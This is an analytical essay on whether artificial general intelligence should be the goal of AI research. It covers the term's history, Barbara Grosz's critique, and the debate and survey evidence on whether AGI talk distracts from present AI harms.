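# Whether Artificial General Intelligence Should Be the Goal of AI Research

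## What does it mean to make AGI the goal of AI research?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Some of the largest AI companies say it is their goal. A number of researchers think it is a bad goal for their field, including the computer scientist Barbara Grosz, who in 2018 called AGI the wrong direction for AI research. People on both sides mean different things by "AGI" and "goal", so the dispute is hard to follow without some definitions and history.

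No system is generally agreed to be AGI, so the clearest example is an imagined one. In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, described machines that could replace human brains in running a factory, piloting an airplane, analyzing intelligence data or planning a battle. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could do the work. Later definitions are also broad but use different standards. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in terms of most economically valuable work, while *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), written on behalf of the company Google DeepMind, defines it in terms of most cognitive tasks.

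Narrow AI does one task or works in one field. AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind launched in 2020, predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins but cannot translate a letter. How narrow a system is does not determine how good it is. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict how it continues) were general but barely articulate.

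Near-term AI work is research on the uses, faults and effects of systems that exist now or soon will. *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* (Hendrix, 2025) gives an example from Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face. She had once worked at a firm that made assistive technology, where the goal was to help people and AGI was not a consideration. Near-term work can also involve general-purpose systems, such as when someone studies what today's chatbots get wrong.

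### How the aim arose

The goal of AGI is older than the term. On August 31, 1955, four researchers proposed that ten men spend two months of the following summer studying "artificial intelligence" at Dartmouth College. Most people credit the phrase to one of the four, John McCarthy, as Brooks notes in *The Origins of Artificial Intelligence*. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) starts from the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence, including learning, precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The four researchers wanted machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They allowed that the computers of the day might be too slow and too small for some of this, but thought the bigger obstacle was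 that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of them.

What they promised for the summer was much smaller. They hoped for a significant advance on one or more of these problems, and they broke the work into seven topics, from neuron nets to the part that randomness plays in creative thinking. So the field began with a general conjecture and a piecemeal plan. A researcher who wants a whole thinking machine can claim descent from Dartmouth, and so can one who has spent a career on translation, which makes "the field's original goal" a weaker argument for AGI than it sounds. (The age of a goal is not much of a reason to keep it, in any case.)

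The early projects to build a whole thinking machine failed. Wang (2007), an AGI researcher, recounts in *Artificial General Intelligence* that mainstream researchers turned to solutions for particular domains in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because they had come to see how hard the problem was. He thinks this left the field with an identity crisis, as a set of loosely related subfields with no common foundation. But over those decades, according to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, AI made much greater progress on single tasks such as playing chess, diagnosing patients and forecasting. By the 1990s, during one of the field's periodic slumps, anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was considered "a nutcase", the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel told Musser.

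Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that their provisional title was "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love the term, but he preferred it to "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using. Calling other AI "weak" by contrast seemed needlessly insulting to the people who had built a chess champion like Deep Blue, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds. Another merit of the new term was that it recalled the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel learned some years later that Gubrud had used the term first.

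The book came out in 2005 by Goertzel's account and in 2006 by Wang's. About 40 researchers attended a workshop in 2006, and since the mainstream had not taken up their view, they started their own conference in 2008 and their own journal in 2009. Wang writes that many of them saw AGI as simply the original AI, with a G added to distinguish it from the problem-specific work that had taken over the label. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* also traces the term to computer scientists frustrated with where their field was going. Gubrud had used the phrase in a warning about an arms race, but Goertzel's circle used it to object to their colleagues' choice of goals, so for them the term was always partly about what AI research should aim for.

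### Whose goal?

AGI can be the goal of a person, a company or a whole field, and an objection to it as the goal of one may not apply to the others.

In August 2010, Demis Hassabis gave a conference talk about ways of building AGI, an ambition most of his field did not share. According to a profile republished by the Society of Petroleum Engineers, he stalled before he could say the term. Such an ambition needs about as much justification as a mathematician's choice of an unsolved problem. Others may think it hopeless, but the researcher is mainly devoting their own time to it. The ambition need not include deploying anything. Researchers who work on ACT-R, a computer model of the mind that Wang counts among AGI projects, want to understand how people organize knowledge and produce intelligent behavior.

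AGI became a company's goal that same year, when Hassabis, Legg and others founded DeepMind. Companies have investors, customers and competitors, so outsiders have more of a stake in their goals.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI states that its mission is to ensure that AGI, which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", benefits all of humanity. It has chosen to pursue this mission by trying to build AGI itself, but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else to do so. If another project that shares its values and its care for safety comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI commits to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI argues that it has to be at the cutting edge of what AI can do in order to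 deal with AGI's effects on society, and that advocacy alone would not be enough.

Someone could agree that AGI, if it arrives, should benefit everyone, and still think that OpenAI should not be trying to build it. They would be disputing the charter's reason for building it, which is an empirical claim about influence. One could accept or reject that claim without any view on whether AGI is a sensible scientific aim.

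The wording of the mission has hardly changed since. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, restates it in one line and adds the goal of putting "truly general AI" in the hands of as many people as possible. He also writes that either a few companies or people at large will control superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human performance in nearly every field. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes the new principles as shifting the emphasis from a future AGI to present questions of power. That seems fair about the emphasis, though the aim remains.

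Google DeepMind's mission, as stated on the page for its *Finding humour in AI*, is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. The statement does not mention AGI. In describing its history and hopes, however, the company says that DeepMind began with an approach to building "general AI systems" and that it expects AI to lead ultimately to AGI. Several of its best-known results are narrow systems, such as AlphaFold and AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at the board game Go. A company can have AGI as its purpose for years while many of its staff work on proteins and weather forecasts, so a mission statement is poor evidence of what people there work on.

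No one person sets the goals of AI research, so when critics speak of AGI as a north-star goal, they mean a distant aim that everyone in the field is supposed to work toward. Hendrix spoke to three of the more than a dozen researchers who wrote a paper against treating AGI that way: Mitchell, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and Eryk Salvaggio. Mitchell described what they call an illusion of consensus, in which people talk about AGI as though everyone knew what it was and agreed that it was good, and other ideas about what is worth pursuing get dropped without anyone having argued against them.

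That objection is to AGI as a whole field's goal. It hardly applies to Hassabis in 2010, because one man's unpopular ambition doesn't create an illusion of consensus. Blili-Hamelin himself told Hendrix that he was surprised to find so many accounts of AGI thoughtful, and that he didn't think focusing on the concept made the work unrigorous or unimportant. Someone can hold that view and still want the field as a whole to stop treating AGI as its goal. Conversely, a worry about companies racing each other is no reason for a university group to give up on ACT-R.

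In practice, the separation is incomplete. A company with enough money can hire a field's researchers and influence which topics are popular, and governments can adopt a company's goal. Hendrix recalls the launch of the Stargate data center project at the White House in January 2025, where Masayoshi Son of the investment firm SoftBank told President Trump to expect AGI within his term. Anyone who objects to the north star by pointing to OpenAI needs evidence of how far company missions have influenced the rest of AI research.

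### Objections that people run together

Goertzel and Wang collected eight common doubts about AGI for the proceedings of their 2006 workshop. These include that AGI is impossible, that it is too early to work on it, that it is dangerous, and that general-purpose systems are not as good as special-purpose ones. Some of these doubts are hard to reconcile, since AGI cannot hurt anyone if nobody can build it, although the attempt to build it might.

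People who think AGI is impossible sometimes take it to mean a machine that can solve every problem. Wang replies that no AGI researcher has proposed such a machine. He and Goertzel meant a system with the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given the proper experience. Goertzel concedes that no real intelligence will ever be totally general, and claims only that some systems are more general than others. Defining AGI this way answers the objection that no machine can solve every problem, but it cannot show that anyone can build a system as general as a person.

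The objection that AGI is far off can support the view that research on it now is premature, or that there are more pressing things to worry about. Unlike the other objections, it gives no reason to avoid AGI once AGI is near.

The danger objection depends on AGI being possible, and it gets stronger as AGI gets closer. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud applies it to states. Once machines can run the factories and the weapons, a country that falls behind in an arms race may fall behind very fast, so rivals have reason to build up first and perhaps to strike first. Bengio's *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* starts from the leading AI companies' declared goals and the trend in capabilities, and takes both seriously. Wang answers that many of the fears rest on misconceptions, and that speeding up AGI research is the way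 to solve the open problems. That is a reasonable answer to dangers that come from not understanding the machines, but a bad answer to Gubrud, who sees speed as a large part of the trouble. OpenAI's charter expresses concern about a race late in AGI development that leaves no time for adequate safety precautions, so one can share some of the danger objection and still pursue AGI.

Another objection is that AGI is a poor goal whatever its date, because research aimed at it goes worse, or serves people worse, than research aimed at something else. Someone can hold this view while accepting that AGI is possible and may come next year, and without expecting a catastrophe. The doubt about general-purpose systems on Goertzel and Wang's list is an old form of this objection. It has a partial reply, since today's language models can, as Musser notes, call on other programs where they are weak, so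 a general system can use specialized ones. Mitchell's complaint about an illusion of consensus is a newer form, which better tools do not address.

It matters which of these someone is defending, because a good answer to one gets mistaken for an answer to all. For example, "AGI is coming soon" is a reply to the claim that it is far off, but not to the claim that it is a poor goal, and it gives people who think AGI is dangerous more reason to worry.

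The charge that AGI distracts AI research belongs mostly with the last objection, though it also relies partly on the claim that AGI is far off. The charge combines four claims, any of which could be true while the others are false. The attention claim is that talk of distant AGI scenarios reduces concern for the harms AI does now. The resource claim is that pursuing AGI takes money, people and computing from more useful AI research. The guidance claim is that AGI is too vague or too contested to guide research. The direction claim is that research should aim at systems that complement people rather than replace them.

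At the end of 2026, leading companies openly pursue AGI or superintelligence, and some people say the goal has already been reached. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither specified a definition or a test. In November, Elon Musk announced that superintelligence had also arrived. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026).

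## What did Barbara Grosz argue?

Barbara Grosz is a Harvard computer scientist who has worked on AI since the 1970s, mostly on how computers could hold a conversation and work in a group. She was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies, from 1993 to 1995, and was the first woman in that role. Her case against AGI takes up about a page of *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), the futurist Martin Ford's book of interviews with leading AI researchers.

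As a graduate student at Berkeley, Grosz asked the computer scientist Alan Kay for a thesis topic. He suggested a program that would read a children's story and retell it from one character's point of view. She realized this would be very hard, because children's stories also pass on a culture, and she moved to a project on speech systems that would help people get tasks done. To find out how people talk during a task, she put an expert and an apprentice in separate rooms and had the expert explain the job. The structure of their dialogues followed the structure of the task. She and Candy Sidner later extended this analysis to the purposes behind what people say. For example, someone who tells a computer that the printer is broken wants it to get the printer fixed, not just record the fact.

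Her research on dialogue led her to multi-agent systems, the study of programs that act autonomously among other programs or people, and to a formal model of collaboration. By the time she spoke to Ford, she was using this work to help doctors share information about children with complex medical conditions, who may see 12 or 15 doctors each. So she came to the question of AGI after four decades of work on one of the hardest parts of human intelligence to reproduce. She was thrilled to see AI making a difference in the world, which she had not expected in her lifetime.

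### The exchange about AGI

Ford told Grosz that many of her colleagues were interested in building independent, alien intelligences. "They read too much science fiction!" she replied. He then asked whether AGI was achievable. She answered with a story from the late 1970s, when another student told her it was a good thing they didn't care about money, because AI would never amount to anything. She said she often thought about that prediction and knew she had no crystal ball.

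Grosz said, "I don't think AGI is the right direction to go." She called the focus on AGI "ethically dangerous" because it raises issues of people without jobs and robots run amok. She thought these were fine issues to think about, but they were very far in the future, and she found it unfortunate to let such frightening scenarios distract from the many ethical issues that existing AI systems raise. People have wondered for centuries, at least since the Golem of Prague, whether humanity could create something as smart as a human, and she was not going to try to stop them. But she did not consider thinking about AGI the best use of our resources, "including our intelligence".

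Grosz was speaking in a conversation, and some of her remarks are imprecise. The danger she describes comes from the focus on AGI, although "ethically dangerous" sounds like a warning about AGI itself. People who are worrying about robots running amok are not worrying about what software does today. She also moves between building AGI and thinking about it. "The right direction to go" is a judgement about what researchers should build, while her remark about resources concerns what people spend their time thinking about. People can do either without the other, as when a philosopher writes about superintelligence for years without building anything.

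### The argument in steps

Grosz did not set out her reasons as premises, but they go into steps fairly easily:

1. The consequences people fear from AGI, such as lost jobs and robots out of control, are very far in the future. (Empirical: a forecast.)
2. The AI systems people use now already raise ethical problems. (Empirical about what the systems do, and a value judgement about what counts as a problem.)
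3. Attention and resources are limited. (Empirical.)
4. AGI scenarios take some of that attention and some of those resources away from present problems. (Empirical: a claim about cause and effect.)
5. Present problems have a better claim on attention and resources than distant ones. (A value judgement.)
6. Therefore, AGI is not the best use of the resources we have. (The conclusion.)

Grosz never states the fifth step, but the conclusion doesn't follow without something like it. Someone could agree that AGI is far off, that present systems are flawed and that attention is scarce, and still think an hour spent on preventing a distant catastrophe is worth more than an hour spent on phone assistants. Grosz might answer that we can see what present systems get wrong and act on it, whereas thinking about AGI in 2018 was mostly guesswork. That would make the premise partly an empirical claim about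 where effort gets results. She did not give this answer, though it seems to be in the spirit of her remarks.

She gave no date or probability for AGI. "Very far in the future" is a surprisingly firm forecast, since she had just said she had no crystal ball, but perhaps she meant only that nobody in 2018 knew how to get there. When Ford asked about the hurdles, she named two. One is that every AI system of the time had specialized abilities, and it is hard to get from those to an intelligence that moves flexibly between domains and can think about the future as well as the present.

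The other hurdle is that AGI would need data on a very wide range of human behavior. Grosz thought collecting it would mean "being Big Brother" and watching a lot of people. This objection is ethical as well as technical, and it holds however far off AGI is, because the watching would happen while people were trying to build it, whether or not they succeeded. Grosz raised the point only as a hurdle, though, and did not use it to support her claim that AGI is the wrong direction.

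Job losses also complicate the forecast. Grosz put them among AGI's distant consequences, but when Ford pointed out that narrow AI could also displace workers, she said that concerned her. She gave the example of customer service, where companies had replaced knowledgeable staff with cheaper workers who could only follow a script, and then replaced those workers with software, which made for bad jobs and bad service. She therefore treated job losses as both a far-off distraction and a present problem. Someone who worries about AGI taking people's jobs may be partly worrying about a problem that Grosz thinks deserves attention.

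Earlier in the interview, Grosz separately argued that we could make much more progress on AI that is good for people if, instead of trying to replace people or build general AI, we worked out what existing capabilities are good and bad for and how people and systems could complement each other. Whether this aim would lead to more progress is an empirical question, though it depends on a value judgement about what is good for people. Her claim does not depend on AGI being far off or distracting people.

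Grosz joked in *Designing AI to Complement Humanity*, a talk for Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, that there is already a perfectly wonderful way to produce human intelligence, and it takes a man and a woman. She also saw little reason to make human intelligence the target because it is limited in some ways. Whichever aim researchers choose, she argued, their systems will have to operate among people. Even a fully autonomous car has to deal with pedestrians and cyclists.

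In *Artificial intelligence will support people, not replace them*, an interview for the chemical company BASF's magazine, Grosz said it would be a "terrible mistake" to replace physicians and teachers. AI can process large amounts of data, but a patient needs a physician who knows them in depth. A teacher with 30 or 40 students at computers cannot keep track of them all, and her group had been building software that detects which students are stuck and alerts the teacher.

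Grosz puts "replace people" and "build generalized artificial intelligence" together as though they were the same aim, but the software that replaced workers in her customer service example was narrow. Someone might also want a general system to help people with whatever they are doing. Besides criticizing AGI, Grosz suggested replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with the goal of building a machine that is a good team partner.

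### Her examples of present problems

The present problems Grosz described to Ford are mostly mundane compared with a robot uprising. If you asked a phone assistant in 2018 for the nearest emergency room, it would name the nearest hospital. If you asked where to get a sprained ankle treated, it would probably show you a web page about treating sprained ankles. That failure is harmless for an ankle, but it could lead to a death if you were asking because you thought someone had had a heart attack. People assume a machine that can answer one of these questions can answer the other, because a person could. The danger comes from the gap between what a system can do and what its users have reason to expect. Better assistants may answer both questions, but the problem remains as long as they are good at some things and unexpectedly bad at others.

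Grosz also gave the example of medical data. She said that until a few years earlier, medical research used only males, even when the subjects were mice, because females had hormones. Age causes a similar problem, since older people need different doses of a medicine than younger people. A computer system can now search more papers than any person could read and run statistics on the results, but if most of the papers describe work on males, its conclusions are limited in the same way.

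Ford objected that this problem isn't exclusive to AI, because human researchers also work from flawed data. Grosz agreed, but thought it was dangerous in medicine to be careless about the limits of one's data. When he suggested that more diverse photographs would fix face recognition, which worked best on white men, she said that faces were just the easiest example and that biased data was a problem everywhere, including in policing.

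Her third example is more about marketing than engineering. Elon Musk said that Tesla's cars had "autopilot", which in her view they did not, when he could have said they had driver assistance. People believe the name, trust the car too much and have accidents. The harm comes partly from what a company claims about its system, so a better algorithm is only one of the remedies.

These cases are good evidence that present AI raises ethical problems, but much weaker evidence that AGI draws attention away from them. Grosz attributed the problems to skewed research, a misleading name, and designers who did not think enough about people. She did not trace any of these causes to distraction by AGI. Distraction might still help explain why such problems go unfixed, but showing that would require other evidence.

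### What she did not claim

Grosz called the hurdles to AGI "really hard questions", but she did not say that AGI is impossible. In her story, the student who thought AI would never amount to anything serves as a cautionary example.

Grosz also supported work on safety. When Ford asked whether there was too much focus on existential threats, she replied that somebody could easily put something very bad on a drone, and said of thinking about how to design safe systems, "I would never say not to do that." A weaponized drone is not much like the threats Ford was asking about, so it is hard to tell how seriously she took those. She found it too extreme to say that all AI research should stop until someone has worked out how to avoid every such threat. She thought it would be harmful to give up the ways AI can improve the world because of perceived longer-term threats.

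She also saw a place for legislation and regulation, though she wanted good design to come first. She argued that if social scientists and ethicists work with engineers on a system's design, regulation has to deal only with the problems design could not solve, and governments are less likely to overreact or to try to repair a bad system afterwards. When Ford raised the concern that regulation might let China get ahead, Grosz said that stopping or severely restricting AI research would do so, but that taking ethics into account while developing AI would not. She made an exception for weapons, where she saw "extraordinary danger" and no quick answer to what happens if an enemy builds them and we don't.

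Grosz also saw value in looking decades ahead. She told Ford that technologists have to consider the long-range implications of what they build. In the same year, she and Peter Stone wrote *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and its Impact* (2018) about the One Hundred Year Study on AI, the idea for which grew out of an earlier AAAI panel on long-term AI futures. A panel is to meet about every five years, for at least a century, to reassess the state of AI and its effects on society. Supporting such a study is consistent with calling AGI a distraction, since each panel examines the AI that exists by then. But it does mean that her complaint was about particular scenarios and how much attention they get, rather than about long-term thinking in general.

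### Embedded EthiCS

Grosz told Ford that technologists can choose what to build, even in a capitalist system where people will buy anything that saves money. She wanted computer science students to learn to think about ethics along with the efficiency and elegance of their code. She and the philosopher Alison Simmons founded Harvard's Embedded EthiCS program for this purpose.

It began with a course on intelligent systems and their ethical challenges, which Grosz designed in 2015 and taught with colleagues from philosophy. By its second year, 140 people were competing for 30 places, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Harvard works to embed ethics in computer science curriculum* (2019). In her Stanford keynote *Embedded EthiCS*, Grosz (2023) described one class activity. Students imagined they were on the "money team" of a social media company that had just signed up an advertiser with a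 new fitness product. They had to list five features of a user's profile or data that an algorithm might use to decide who would see the ad. The instructions contained nothing about ethics, which would presumably also be true if they were given such a task at work.

Other computer scientists at Harvard were interested but lacked the expertise to teach ethics, so the program pairs them with philosophers. A philosophy graduate student and a computer science professor look through an existing course for an ethical topic that arises naturally from its material. The graduate student chooses readings and develops a case study and assignments, and they teach the session together. Topics include the spread of false information on social networks, and statistical inferences about people in hiring and criminal justice. The program also has a module for applied algebra.

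Simmons told the Harvard Gazette that a separate ethics course can give students the idea that ethics comes after the "real" work. The program's premise, as Grosz, Grant and colleagues (2019) put it in *Embedded EthiCS*, is that computing technologies are not value-neutral and that a technology's particular design may have profound social implications. If so, someone who leaves ethics until the design is finished has already made some of the ethical choices.

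Four courses took part in the spring of 2017 and five that fall, according to Harvard Magazine (2019). By the spring of 2023, Grosz counted 47 courses and 9,500 students. The Harvard Philosophy Department has shared a description of the program as the first of its kind in the country and a model for other universities. The course and student counts don't show whether students went on to build different systems. In 2023, Grosz still listed developing assessment methods among her current and future projects.

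The program puts her argument into practice fairly directly, since its philosophers and computer scientists spend their time on the kinds of software that students will soon be writing. But it does little to test the argument, because someone could support every part of the program and still want to build AGI. According to the Harvard Gazette (2020), students learn to ask "Should I build it, and if so, how?" A graduate who joins OpenAI has at least as much reason to ask this as one who works on hospital records.

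### Her statements since 2018

Grosz does not appear to have discussed AGI by name in public since the interview, but she has written about what AI research is for. Gal and Grosz (2022), in *Multi-Agent Systems*, write that for many decades the field's core challenge was to find out whether computers could perform intelligent behaviors at all, such as playing chess or holding a conversation. They argue that its core challenges now are to build systems that work effectively and safely for people and their societies. Grosz told Ford something similar, but as a recommendation rather than a description of the field. The description is debatable, since OpenAI and DeepMind were both pursuing AGI at the time. Gal and Grosz also thought that people were still far ahead of AI in reasoning about causes and about what would have happened if things had gone differently.

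ChatGPT came out later that year. In her 2023 keynote, Grosz showed a slide calling dialogue systems "an unmet challenge", with a 2015 exchange in which a child says that her sister helped with her project and then destroyed it. The system's replies include a cheerful request to hear more and, later, a suggestion that the child tell her sister how cool she is. Below the exchange, Grosz had added, "And now there's ChatGPT and its siblings." The line's placement suggests that she expected large language models to raise similar ethical problems, though a single line on a slide is weak evidence.

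In April 2023, Grosz signed an open letter with 18 other past, present and incoming presidents of AAAI. They wrote that AI was already improving people's lives, and listed concerns about errors, bias, privacy, misuse and jobs. They asked governments to ensure that scientists have the resources to study large-scale models, and encouraged more work on both the short-term and long-term effects of AI. The letter does not mention AGI. Grosz had earlier called distant scenarios a distraction, so the letter's equal treatment of short-term and long-term effects is a change of emphasis. But it is weak evidence that she changed her mind, because 19 people agreed on the text.

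## Does talk of AGI draw attention away from the harms of present AI?

In 2018 Grosz said, without giving evidence, that AGI scenarios take attention away from the problems of existing systems. Others have since made the same charge more forcefully, and a few have tested parts of it.

The claim that talk of AGI draws attention away from the harms of present AI means that people care less about those harms than they would if nobody talked about distant AGI scenarios. This is hard to prove because nobody can observe a world without such talk. Even if newspapers covered extinction heavily while governments neglected biased software, the coverage might not have caused the neglect. A rise in concern about present harms wouldn't refute the claim either, because concern might have risen further without the talk of AGI.

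Calling talk of AGI a "distraction" implies that it deserves less attention than the harms of present AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes an interview with Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who complained that a focus on existential threats takes attention from what is really important now. She also thought it very unlikely that AI would destroy humanity. Someone who thinks extinction likely could agree that this focus takes attention from present harms and still approve of it.

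Most of the dispute, and nearly all of the evidence, concerns talk of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. But companies also promise that AGI will cure diseases and make everyone rich, and these promises might distract people from present harms too.

### Ways it could happen

The simplest possibility is that people can only worry about so much, so someone who fears extinction from AI has less concern left for hiring software that rejects women. If so, in a survey, people who have just read about extinction should rate present harms as less serious than others do.

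News space is limited as well. An editor with room for one AI story may choose one about the end of the world, and readers then never hear about the hiring software, even though they are no less concerned about the harms they know of. Lawmakers also have limited time, and a committee can't spend the same hearing on both superintelligence and medical software. Blake Richards and colleagues raised this kind of concern in Noema in 2023, writing that talk of extinction could distract regulators, the public and other AI researchers from surveillance, disinformation and the military misuse of AI.

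Companies might also steer the debate toward AGI, because rules about systems that do not exist yet cost them nothing today, while rules about training data cost them money immediately. Warning that their product may become powerful enough to end the world is also a way to advertise it. This could happen even if the public had unlimited attention, because the effect depends on which problems policymakers think they are solving.

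Talk of AGI could instead draw attention to the harms of present AI. Someone who starts to worry about AI escaping human control may wonder what else is wrong with it.

### The dispute of 2023

Two years before Grosz's interview, Baum (2016), who studies catastrophic risks, quoted Kate Crawford of Microsoft making the same complaint, that superintelligence is a distraction from AI's very real problems today. The argument became much more public in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT.

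On March 28, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 2,000 people signed it, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and others on the harms of large language models. Gebru and her co-authors responded three days later in a statement on the website of DAIR (2023), the research institute she founded.

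They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to help people identify synthetic media. But they objected that it addressed none of the harms already under way: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. According to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that ignoring active harms was a privilege some people don't have.

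The statement also objects to the letter's phrase "powerful digital minds" because the phrase credits machines with agency, when the responsibility belongs to whoever builds them. This objection has little to do with attention, since someone can follow every scandal about hiring software and still blame "the algorithm". If talk of AGI encourages that habit, it does some damage even to people who pay close attention to present harms.

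In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply on the fast.ai website, argues that other AI risks are as important and much more urgent, and that the harms people fear from a rogue AI are likely to come much earlier from a "rogue human" using AI. The Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* argues that attention to imagined long-term risks does a disservice to the people and the planet that the technology affects today.

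The journal Nature made the same charge in an editorial that June, using the headline to urge people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. In Swoboda and colleagues' summary, the editors thought doomsday talk feeds a race among nations to develop AI and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. They also claimed that the image of an all-powerful machine attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. So the editorial's argument is mostly about the influence of companies, and less about limits on how much readers can worry about.

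The philosopher Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, replied that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. He estimated that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and took that as a very crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from a technology that threatens the species. He considered the objection that this principle would forbid almost anything, as long as someone imagines a big enough disaster. He answered that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. He thought Nature's editors could not have had the expertise to dismiss scientists such as Stuart Russell.

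Price may well be right about how to treat risks, but that is mainly a reason to keep thinking about catastrophe. It doesn't show that doing so takes no attention away from present harms, although Price also asks why we shouldn't care about both. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a UK House of Lords committee took both concerns seriously. The committee warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers, but also said that nobody could rule out catastrophic risks.

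### AGI talk as an excuse

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres asked how AGI became a dominant goal. On DAIR's page for their paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they trace much of the motivation to values that they say are rooted in Anglo-American eugenics. "TESCREAL" is their acronym for a group of beliefs that includes transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to enhance themselves, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, doubts that the label is at all informative about the people it is supposed to describe.

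The dispute over the history of AGI as a goal matters little to whether talk of AGI draws attention away from present harms. If some AGI developers do expect a utopia of trillions of people, that might explain why biased software seems minor to them. But we can't tell from the goal's origins how talk of AGI affects newspaper readers, most of whom have never heard of transhumanism.

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender made a stronger charge. In Scientific American in 2023, they accused AI labs of misdirecting regulators toward imaginary scenarios. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) extended this criticism to the promises made about AGI. They called AGI a vague term for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance, and "conveniently also a means to avoid accountability" for companies taking in billions of dollars of private and public money.

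One of their examples is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who said that we shouldn't worry about the emissions from AI systems because AGI will solve climate change. I would count this as the most convincing kind of case for the claim that talk of AGI draws attention away from present harms, except that it isn't quite about attention. Schmidt mentions the emissions and then excuses them with a benefit from a machine that does not exist.

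Hanna and Bender also say that promises of AGI motivate the Stargate data center project and helped motivate a ten-year ban on state-level AI regulation, which the US House of Representatives passed in 2025 as part of a funding bill. Such a ban would affect present harms. But companies have other reasons to dislike regulation, and Hanna and Bender do not show how many votes the promise of AGI changed.

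### What happens when people read about extinction

The main direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Nobody took part in more than one. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a result that suits them afterwards.

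One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about AI's immediate risks, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi kept the style constant by having ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times.

Everyone then rated statements about what AI might do. In the first survey, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, a given problem. They realized that this question might mix up how probable a problem is with how bad it would be, so in the second survey they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In the third survey, they asked all three questions.

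The existential headlines did make people more worried about existential risk. Ratings of AI's capability to cause it rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first survey and by 0.25 in the third. If worry is in fixed supply, ratings of immediate risks should have fallen. The table gives the effect of the existential headlines on those ratings, compared with the control group. (A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a result, and the adjustment allows for the number of hypotheses.)

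| Rating of immediate risks | Survey | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

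Six of the seven effects are increases, including the only one clearly distinguishable from chance. The seventh is a drop of 0.42 points in the impact rating in the second survey, which narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Taken alone, that would be some evidence of distraction, but the drop did not recur in the larger third survey. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

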